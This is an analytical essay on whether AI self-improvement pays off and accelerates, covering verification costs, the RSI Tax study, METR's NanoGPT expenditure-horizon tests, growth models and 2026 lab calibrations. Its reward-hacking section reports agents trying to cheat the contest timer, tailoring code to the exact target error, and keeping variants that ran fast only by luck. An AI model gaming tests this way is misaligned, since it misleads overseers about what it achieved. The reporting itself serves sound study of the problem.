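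A system can also use its self-model to discard bad candidates before testing them. Suppose the model's predictions let through 80 per cent of the good candidates and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, the system then tests 8 good and 18 bad ones. Most of these still fail, but the system skips the other 74 tests, so it uses 51 million tokens per improvement instead of 100 million.

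Real tests make mistakes. Let *r* be the chance that the test accepts a real improvement, *f* the chance that it accepts a harmful change, and *L* the loss per task from a harmful change. If every candidate that isn't an improvement is harmful, the condition becomes

*H*(*prs* − (1 − *p*)*fL*) > *g* + *v*

The expression in brackets can be negative, in which case a longer horizon makes the modification less worthwhile, because the losses from bad changes build up faster than the savings from good ones. A Gödel machine with true axioms keeps *f* at zero, but this requires an enormous search for proofs.

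### Small gains need large tests

Suppose an agent solves half its tasks and a change raises that rate slightly. Luck also moves the score up and down, so a test needs enough tasks to tell the two apart. By the usual standard, a change that does nothing should look like a real difference only 5 per cent of the time, and a real gain of the expected size should show up 80 per cent of the time. If each version attempts its own random sample, each needs about this many tasks:

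*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *q*(1 − *q*) / *d*²

Here *q* is the pass rate and *d* is the gain. The normal distribution gives 1.96 for a two-sided significance level of 5 per cent and 0.84 for a power of 80 per cent.

| Gain to detect, from a 50% pass rate | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |

A gain one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many tasks to detect. At 2 million tokens a task, checking for a one-point gain would take about 160 billion tokens for the two versions together. If Hanson is right that progress consists of thousands of small insights, verifying them one by one could take far more compute than finding them.

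Paired tests, such as the one Fan and colleagues used, reduce the number of tasks needed by giving both versions the same ones. Only tasks on which the results differ help to show which version is better. If *D* is the share of such tasks and *d* is the gain to be detected, the test needs roughly 7.85 × *D*/*d*² tasks. When two versions differ on 10 per cent of tasks, detecting a five-point gain takes about 310 tasks and a one-point gain about 7,850. Pairing works best for small edits that leave most of the agent's behaviour unchanged. If the two versions' results are unrelated, *D* is about one half and pairing does not reduce the number of tasks needed.

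Many self-improving agents use far smaller tests than these. Suppose a system tests the old and new versions on four tasks each and accepts the new one if it solves more. If the old version has a 50 per cent pass rate, a new version that is no better is accepted 36 per cent of the time. One that is 20 points better is accepted 60 per cent of the time, and one that is 20 points worse 17 per cent of the time. With *r* = 0.60, *f* = 0.17 and equal gains and losses, accepted changes do more harm than good on average unless at least 22 per cent of candidates are real improvements.

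### The RSI Tax

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures what several self-improving agents gained by modifying themselves and what they spent to do it. The RSI Tax is the number of tokens an agent spends on improving itself rather than on its tasks, including tokens spent on changes it rejects.

Each agent worked through 194 tasks with each of two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Of these, 105 were changes to seven software projects, in chains of 15, and 89 were varied command-line tasks. The agents carried what they learned from one command-line task to the next but started afresh with each software project. The researchers recorded the result of every task before the agent could learn from it. The models' weights stayed fixed.

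One of the six agents never changed. ReasoningBank stored lessons in a memory, EvoSkill searched for reusable skills, and Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrote the harness. The sixth agent was deliberately simple and kept a note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model read excerpts from recent failures and revised the note, and the agent used the new version without testing it first.

| Agent | Average accuracy | Tokens spent on tasks (billions) | RSI Tax (billions of tokens) | Verification as a share of the tax |
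|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54.5% | 0.93 | 0 | – |
| ReasoningBank | 53.6% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 0.90 | 1.65 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 0.93 | 2.10 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 0.96 | 1.77 | 93.6% |
| Simple note | 59.2% | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0% |

The simple note had or tied for the highest accuracy with both models on both sets of tasks. On average, it used 65.6 per cent fewer total tokens than Meta-Harness, 68.2 per cent fewer than RRSI and 71.0 per cent fewer than EvoSkill.

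Verification makes up most of the overhead of self-modification because testing a candidate means running the whole agent again. On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-test programs it already had, compared with 182 million on the tasks themselves. Some of this re-testing was due to the study's design. The original EvoSkill tests candidates on a fixed set of tasks, but in this study the test set changed as new tasks arrived, so old scores went out of date.

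Other tests could not have led to a change. Meta-Harness accepted a new harness only if it scored higher than the current one. At one point the current harness already solved every task in the test set, but Meta-Harness still spent 604,000 tokens testing a new candidate. Between 24 and 64 per cent of the tax in ReasoningBank, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI went on changes that no later task used, though an agent can't always know in advance which changes will go unused.

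The verification was expensive but weak, because Meta-Harness and EvoSkill tested candidates on only the two or four most recent tasks, so few that luck can easily decide the result. Using the note without testing it avoided that expense, and a bad note did limited damage because the model could ignore it or rewrite it four tasks later. Skipping the test would be much riskier for a change to the agent's control code.

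The ranking by accuracy is less certain than the difference in cost. Across both models, the agent with the note solved 225 of 388 tasks, Meta-Harness 217 and the unchanged agent 207. With 388 tasks per agent, an unpaired test reliably detects only a gain of about 10 percentage points, and the note's lead over Meta-Harness is 2. The agents attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise, but each attempted them only once and in one order. The study is good evidence that the expensive methods were not worth their cost on these tasks, but weak evidence that the note is the better way to learn.

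### How long one harness would take to pay off

On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek, the unchanged agent used 185.55 million tokens. Meta-Harness used 184.13 million, plus an RSI Tax of 578 million tokens for self-improvement. Excluding the tax, it saved 1.42 million tokens over 89 tasks, or about 16,000 a task. Token savings alone would offset the tax after about 36,000 tasks, and only if Meta-Harness stopped revising the harness. If it kept revising the harness at the same rate, it would use about 6.5 million tokens per task on self-improvement to save about 16,000.

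Token savings leave out the main benefit, which is that Meta-Harness solved 69 tasks and the unchanged agent solved 62. Each of the seven extra solutions took about 82 million tokens, whereas the unchanged agent used about 3 million per task solved. If an extra solution is valued at 3 million tokens, the new harness gains the equivalent of about 250,000 tokens per task and makes up for the tax after about 2,300 tasks. It breaks even much sooner if the alternative is to pay a programmer to solve the task.

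But Meta-Harness still appears to use more tokens per extra solution than the note does. The agent with the note solved eight more tasks than the unchanged agent and used 29 million more tokens, or 3.6 million per extra solution. On the software projects with GPT-6 Luna, the note reduced total token use, because the model used 0.4 million tokens to write notes and 23 million fewer on the tasks.

These short streams put any modification that takes a lot of resources up front at a disadvantage. On the software projects, an agent had only 15 tasks before it lost everything it had learned, while a company might use the same harness for millions of tasks. The fixed weights also mattered because, as Tan and colleagues point out, the model uses tokens to reread any addition to its harness every time. They propose training the model until it no longer needs the addition, then deleting the addition.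 Training takes more resources at first, but the improvement doesn't lengthen later prompts.

### Small savings on very large runs

A tiny improvement can be worth a great deal if *H* is large enough. AlphaEvolve, which Google introduced in 2025, uses Gemini models to write and revise programs and keeps those that score well. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites two of Google's results. AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, and it found a better job-scheduling method, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power.

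If that kernel took up 5 per cent of a training run, the speedup would shorten the run by about 0.9 per cent. On a run that costs $100 million, this would save more than $900,000, and the next run would benefit too. A new kernel is also easy to verify. An engineer can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, check that the outputs match, and time both. A change to an agent's general problem-solving may take thousands of tasks to assess. AlphaEvolve's search therefore had a large *H*, a small *v* and few errors in its tests. Google's two figures don't include the cost of the search, but that cost would have to be very high to outweigh savings on this scale.

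Cheap tests can also make up for a low success rate. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model. Each trial took five minutes on one chip. Over about two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. At an assumed $3 an hour for the chip, each successful change cost about $9 in chip time, including the failed attempts. The successful changes included new random seeds, which suggests that some of the improvement was luck.

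### When people become the better investment

A company can also hire a person to look for improvements. METR (2026) therefore proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent is the better investment only when the budget is smaller than this.

METR estimated how much work improvements take in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the least time on eight chips. Over two years and 82 records, contributors reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that a 1 per cent speedup takes a person about 16 hours, most of them spent on ideas that fail. At $150 an hour, that costs roughly $2,500.

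METR then gave agents built on six models up to $10,000 each, starting from the 78th record. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the spending in most runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. The two models had tried many variants of a program whose running time varies by chance, and kept those that happened to run fast.

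Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5 per cent, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 per cent, with an expenditure horizon of $2,300. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4 per cent. The contest's maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" and judged that the ideas worth adopting made up about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's.

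The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If it costs $1,000 for a person to achieve a 1 per cent speedup, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The true cost may well exceed $2,500, because METR left out about 500 further hours that one contributor had spent thinking and talking about ideas. METR also tested agents working alone, so the results don't show how much agents could help a person.

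Newer models may do considerably better, The Decoder noted in its report on the test. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Evidence from inside the companies is harder to obtain. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

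### Low-hanging apples

If $1,000 spent on an agent buys more progress than $1,000 spent on a person, it may seem that a company should just run the agent again and again. Cunningham and Shetty use a model of apple-picking to explain why this fails. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while a robot picks faster but can reach only a fraction λ, the low ones. If *x* is the amount spent on the robot and *y* the amount spent on the person, the share of apples left on the tree is

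λ*e*^(−*ax* − *hy*) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*hy*)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only the person can pick. The numbers *a* and *h* are the rates at which the robot and the person find apples per dollar. Suppose that the robot can reach 40 per cent of the apples and finds those five times as fast as the person does:

| Budget | Apples picked by the person alone | Apples picked by the robot alone |
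|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 16% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 25% |
| $4,400 | 36% | 36% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 40% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is $4,400, but the best plan is to switch to the person after about $2,000, because by then another dollar spent on the robot brings in no more than a dollar spent on the person. A second $10,000 spent on the robot adds almost nothing, since the robot has by then picked nearly every apple it can reach.

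In this model, a new agent progresses quickly at first, then stalls, and further progress requires a more capable agent. An agent will find less to improve in a program that another agent has already worked on, even if the two are equally good. METR's starting point for NanoGPT included some AI-written improvements, which may have shortened the horizons METR measured.

The model's weakest assumption is that people can find every improvement an agent can. That may be reasonable for tuning a small training program, but mathematicians had worked on matrix multiplication for decades before OpenAI's AI-generated proofs reduced the exponent to 9/4. Agents may find some improvements that people would not find on any realistic budget, and an expenditure horizon measured on one program doesn't show how many there are. The model also assumes a fixed set of possible improvements, although a new idea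 can open up more. Karpathy's agent and the NanoGPT agents fit the model well because they mostly adjusted an existing design.

### Passing the test without improving

In the statistical calculations, a bad change passes by luck, and more testing eventually exposes it. But a change can also pass by exploiting a fault in the test, and then more runs of the same test only repeat the misleading score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system learns to earn a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

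METR had to redesign the NanoGPT task several times after agents tried to cheat. In the final version, agents can't edit the timer or report their own times. The testing program checks that the network is untrained when the clock starts, so agents can't submit one trained beforehand. It also calculates the error itself from the network's predictions.

These rules still did not rule out changes tailored to the exact target error. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that stopped updating part of the network once the error came within about 0.001 of the target. This made the run faster, but the maintainer rejected the change as brittle because it depended on this contest's specific target. The maintainer also rejected a similar idea from Opus 4.8, but thought that some of the underlying techniques were reasonable.

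Memory can also make a score misleading. METR initially started some runs from a record set in November 2024, and Opus 4.7 applied improvements recalled from later records. The program got faster, but the agent hadn't discovered anything, and recall would not help with an unsolved problem. METR left those runs out of its main results.

The risk of accepting a false improvement grows as real improvements become scarce. Suppose 10 per cent of candidate changes are real improvements, 2 per cent raise the score only by exploiting the test, and the test accepts all of these and nothing else. One accepted change in six is then false. If the share of real improvements falls to 1 per cent and the share of exploits stays the same, two in three are false. A system at a local optimum could keep raising its score through false improvements alone.

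New tasks, protected testing programs and human review all reduce *f*, but they also raise *v*. Even a real improvement may be useful only for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish such narrow capabilities from broad ones that are useful across the economy. A narrow improvement can keep self-improvement going if it helps the system find better algorithms, but if it only helps on a benchmark that resembles research, the next generation gains little.

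### Are falling costs shifting the balance?

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of using AI to reach a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In the accompanying summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and about 0.04 cents just under 18 months later. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with less than 50-fold at the average rate.

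The rate at which AI prices are falling is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one earlier estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 25-fold on a second. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that Epoch also found the decline slows, from 66 per cent a quarter at first to 32 per cent two years later. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports that Epoch concedes companies may tune their models to particular tests without an equal gain on real work.

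If a change only saves tokens, cheaper tokens don't make it more worthwhile, because the price falls equally on both sides of the break-even formula. Meta-Harness would still need about 36,000 tasks to break even. Cheaper tokens do help when the benefit is something whose price falls more slowly, such as human labour. At an illustrative 50 cents per million tokens, each extra task that Meta-Harness solved cost about $41. If the price fell 13-fold, that would fall to about $3, which is little to pay for a job that would take a programmer an hour.

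Redwood Research estimates that a model costs about 3 per cent as much as a person on tasks of a length that leading models complete half the time. The cost per task has risen because models now take on longer tasks, but this ratio has not. A company can therefore pay for about 33 attempts by a model for the price of one by a person, so it can afford a low success rate if checking the attempts is cheap.

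Falling prices can also reduce the value of an improvement. On Epoch's trend, the price falls by 10 per cent in about 15 days, so a company could wait two weeks for cheaper models and save as much as it would with a harness that uses 10 per cent fewer tokens. If the new models make the old harness obsolete, *H* shrinks as well. A harness that also suits the next model is worth more, and some harnesses in the earlier experiments did carry over to other models.

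The cost of verifying a modification by experiment is falling more slowly than the cost of AI. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing power. In a $10,000 NanoGPT run that spends 80 per cent of its budget on experiments, making tokens free would save only $2,000. The problem is worse for larger models, because, as METR notes, developers may not learn how well a new pretraining method works on a leading model until they have spent millions of dollars training it.

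## Do improvements make the next improvement easier to find?

A modification can be worth making without leading to further improvements. For self-improvement to continue over many generations, each improved system has to find the next improvement, which gets harder because the easiest ones are found first. Whether the process speeds up or dies away depends on whether the system's ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding the remaining improvements.

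### Reinvestment and recalcitrance

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the deciding quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system's thinking ability grows when the system applies that ability to improving itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. Fermi's team ran the reactor at *k* = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. If a few of the neutrons had not come out late, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

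Yudkowsky described three possible futures, each with a different range of *k*. In the first, *k* is below 1. Most problems take exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gets back only log(*w*). If it adds that gain to *w* and tries again, the next gain is barely larger. If *w* is one million, the first gain is about 13.8 and the second is larger by about 0.00001. In the second future, *k* is just above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually. In the third, *k* is well above 1. Yudkowsky argued that people have never been able to use the gains from science to make their brains larger or faster, but an AI could, so its growth should be much steeper. He did not think anyone knew enough to calculate *k* for AI.

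Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the same contest as a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design work, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that work a given improvement requires. Once a system does most of the design work itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as optimization power, intelligence grows by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls.

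Bostrom gave a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. He claimed that a roughly constant amount of design effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months, which would mean that an improvement of a given size takes less effort as systems improve. If effort grew in proportion to capacity, each doubling would take half as long as the one before.

### When growth sustains itself

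A model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 makes the comparison exact, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, *L* the amount of research labour, and *Ȧ* the amount that research adds to *A* in a year:

*Ȧ* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here λ sets how much extra researchers help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as *A* rises.

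AI adds a second route from *A* back to *Ȧ*, because better algorithms make more capable models, and those models do research. Economists describe the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. Elasticities along a route multiply, and separate routes add up:

total elasticity = (effect of *A* on *Ȧ*) + (effect of *A* on capability) × (effect of capability on *Ȧ*)

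Suppose that β is 0.5, so the direct effect is also 0.5. A 1 per cent gain in algorithms raises capability by 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.3 per cent. The total is then 0.8. If AI takes over more of the research and the 0.3 rises to 0.7, the total becomes 1.2. For a total elasticity *E*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*E* − 1):

| Total elasticity | Growth rate after *A* has risen 10-fold | Growth rate after *A* has risen 100-fold | Result |
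|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% of the original | 40% of the original | Growth fades |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Growth is steady |
| 1.2 | 158% of the original | 251% of the original | Growth accelerates |

A total above 1 is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. It can stop holding, because elasticities change as research proceeds.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a closely related condition. He divides the gain that comes back through AI by the rate at which progress gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number. In the example, this number rises from 0.6 (0.3/0.5) to 1.4 (0.7/0.5). Hiring more people speeds up progress without changing the number, so fast progress is not by itself evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. Acceleration can begin too gradually for anyone to notice. An improvement helps research only once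 the next system is in use, so its effect can grow by at most a factor of 1.4 per development cycle, however fast the research goes.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues asked whether ideas were getting harder to find. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of computing capacity on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end they needed about 18 times as much research effort as at the start.

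This finding is central to the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Harris explains in *Summary* that the finding undermines Bostrom's claim about constant effort. Thorstad also expects AI research to run into physical and financial limits, and its slow components to hold up the rest. He thinks the claim that machines will become many times more intelligent than people within years or months is extraordinary, and that its defenders have not produced evidence to match. For instance, he thinks Chalmers's argument for proportional returns shows at most that returns were high at one moment in the history of computing.

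An 18-fold fall in research productivity doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because progress can accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find, provided that improvements add enough to research effort. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while research effort went through just over four. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity. If the chips had done the research themselves, and twice the capacity had meant twice the research, each doubling of capacity would have added 100 per cent to research effort, when only about 14 per cent was needed to keep the pace steady. Real chips couldn't do the research, so hardware progress was never close to this kind of explosion.

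Thorstad's evidence on performance is more relevant to that proviso. Neil Thompson and colleagues found in 2022 that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but nobody would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

How discouraging this is depends on the units. In chess, 400 extra rating points correspond to ten times the odds of winning, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. For self-improvement, the relevant measure is research output. Linear gains in performance can be enough for acceleration if every extra point raises research output by the same percentage, but growth will fade if each point raises it by less than the last.

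### Measuring the returns to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to estimate which effect is stronger. They assume that AI does all AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so only software improves. Their central quantity, *r*, is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

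They explain it with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. The first doubling takes two papers, and each later one takes more:

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
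| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, *r* is below 1, so difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress fades. In the second, *r* is above 1 and the calculation reaches infinity after eight months, so some limit would have to slow progress before then.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer, but if the first takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Progress that eventually fades can therefore be very rapid at first.

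Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* from earlier work. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raised their best guess to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out new capabilities and better harnesses. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments.

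They answer objections like Thorstad's by pointing out that *r* already includes diminishing returns. They accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero at some physical limit, but see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. They also don't think that months-long training runs would prevent acceleration. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could make its runs three times shorter and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. These replies make acceleration plausible, but 1 is in the middle of the final range for *r*, and both adjustments to that range were based on judgement.

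Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, found problems with the estimates. Measuring research effort by counting published papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a component that language models took from image recognition. Counting one company's staff and computing power instead leaves out the academic work it draws on. Academic resources have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise *r*. To measure research output, researchers have only an average rate of software progress, and must assume that the rate was constant.

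The choice of measure can change the answer. When Ho and Whitfill counted papers, their entire likely range of *r* for language models was above 1. In their figures for OpenAI after 2022, computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With two-thirds of the weight on computing power, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software became about 3 times more efficient each year, which puts *r* at about 0.96.

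Jones's model may also be unsuitable here. He designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, not for a workforce that multiplies a thousandfold. It puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so in the model enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The model also treats progress as an increase in the number of researchers, with no change in their quality. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers are worth one who is twice as intelligent, and the answer could raise or lower *r*.

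### A calibration for 2026

Full automation is not necessary for acceleration, so a more immediate question is whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this by rearranging the condition on total elasticity into a product of three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

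The return to research plays the same role as *r*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms became three times as efficient each year and that research effort, which combines researchers, experiments and AI agents, also tripled each year. The return is the ratio of the two logarithms, ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, multiplying training compute by *e* (about 2.7) went with a rise of about 6.5 points. They assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by a given factor raises the score as much as multiplying compute by that factor, so the third number is 6.5.

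That leaves the middle number, the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the index. The product exceeds 1 if this number exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Algorithms have tripled in efficiency each year because companies tripled their research effort. For AI to replace that outside growth, the capability gained from one tripling of efficiency must triple research effort by itself. A tripling of efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points, and the threshold of roughly 15 per cent per point compounds to a factor of three over those 7 points.

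Cunningham and colleagues compare this with experience since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers whom Anthropic surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point. The product of the three numbers is then 0.56, so the feedback was a little over half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

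### Changing one input

This verdict depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. At the tenfold yearly rate that Ho estimated in 2026, with research effort still tripling, the return to research rises to ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold drops to about 7 per cent per point, and the same fourfold uplift now exceeds it. The table gives the product of the three numbers for different assumptions, including the range of 1.4 to 2 that technical workers reported in a METR survey:

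| Uplift over 16 points | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The product exceeds 1 only if both numbers are at the top of their range, and there are reasons to doubt each of them.

The tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calibration. At 6.5 points for each factor of *e*, a tenfold annual improvement in algorithms would add 15 points a year. Training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year across the industry, would add about 10 more. Claude's score rose only 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8 in 2026. Either algorithms improved less than tenfold a year or capability responded less strongly to the improvements, and either would lower the product. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI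 reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is also growing tenfold a year, the return to research falls back to 1.

The fourfold uplift is probably too high because it comes from engineers' impressions of their own productivity. People may count work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, or notice the hours an agent saves more readily than the hours spent correcting it. Anthropic's own assessment was lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

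Research effort also depends on experiments, not just on engineers' productivity. One 2024 estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If each 1 per cent rise in labour productivity therefore raises total effort by a third of 1 per cent, making labour four times as productive raises effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point. Even with algorithms improving tenfold a year, the product would then be 0.4.

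But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If uplift went from twofold to fourfold within the last four of those points, for example, the response over that stretch would be 17 per cent per point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the same team, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It names the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link, and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

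The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The table shows a similar shortfall for a 1.4-fold uplift and algorithms that improve threefold each year, where the product is about a seventh of what is needed.

A calibration for one company can also miss feedback between companies. Burtsev shows that an industry can be above the threshold even when every company in it is below. For example, two laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's improvements, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Their combined number would be 1.1, which is above the threshold.

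### What the laboratories report

The companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but most of these figures don't measure the response needed for the calibration.

The share of research that AI leads is one possible measure, but it reflects how much responsibility AI has rather than how fast research goes. If AI did a quarter of a fixed amount of work instantly, while people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only a third faster. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since its work still takes time and supervision.

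The share of code written by AI is a measure of volume. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports one such share. According to Favaro and Clark's essay for Anthropic, each engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But in August Anthropic did not believe that its research had even doubled in speed, so most of the extra code evidently did not produce extra research progress.

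OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) measures how long agents run. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. An agent's day may produce much less or much more than a person's. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, although the company had more computing power to run them on. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

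OpenAI's next report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), is more informative because it measures results. It estimates that agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. This is still an opinion, but researchers had to weigh the tools against something they value. If a team of six with agents is worth a team of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is much closer to the METR survey than to Anthropic's fourfold figure.

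Outside organisations test models directly on research tasks. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) scores how well a model does language model research on its own, compared with published results, human researchers and leading models. Such an index measures the ability to do research, but not how much sooner the next model arrives as a result. RAND's Sarma and colleagues note that no company systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

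### Acceleration in narrow abilities

The calibration treats capability as a single number, but only the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms feed back into algorithmic progress. These abilities can therefore improve faster and faster while broad abilities do not. Cunningham and colleagues think this outcome is more likely in the near term, because AI improves fastest on tasks that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics.

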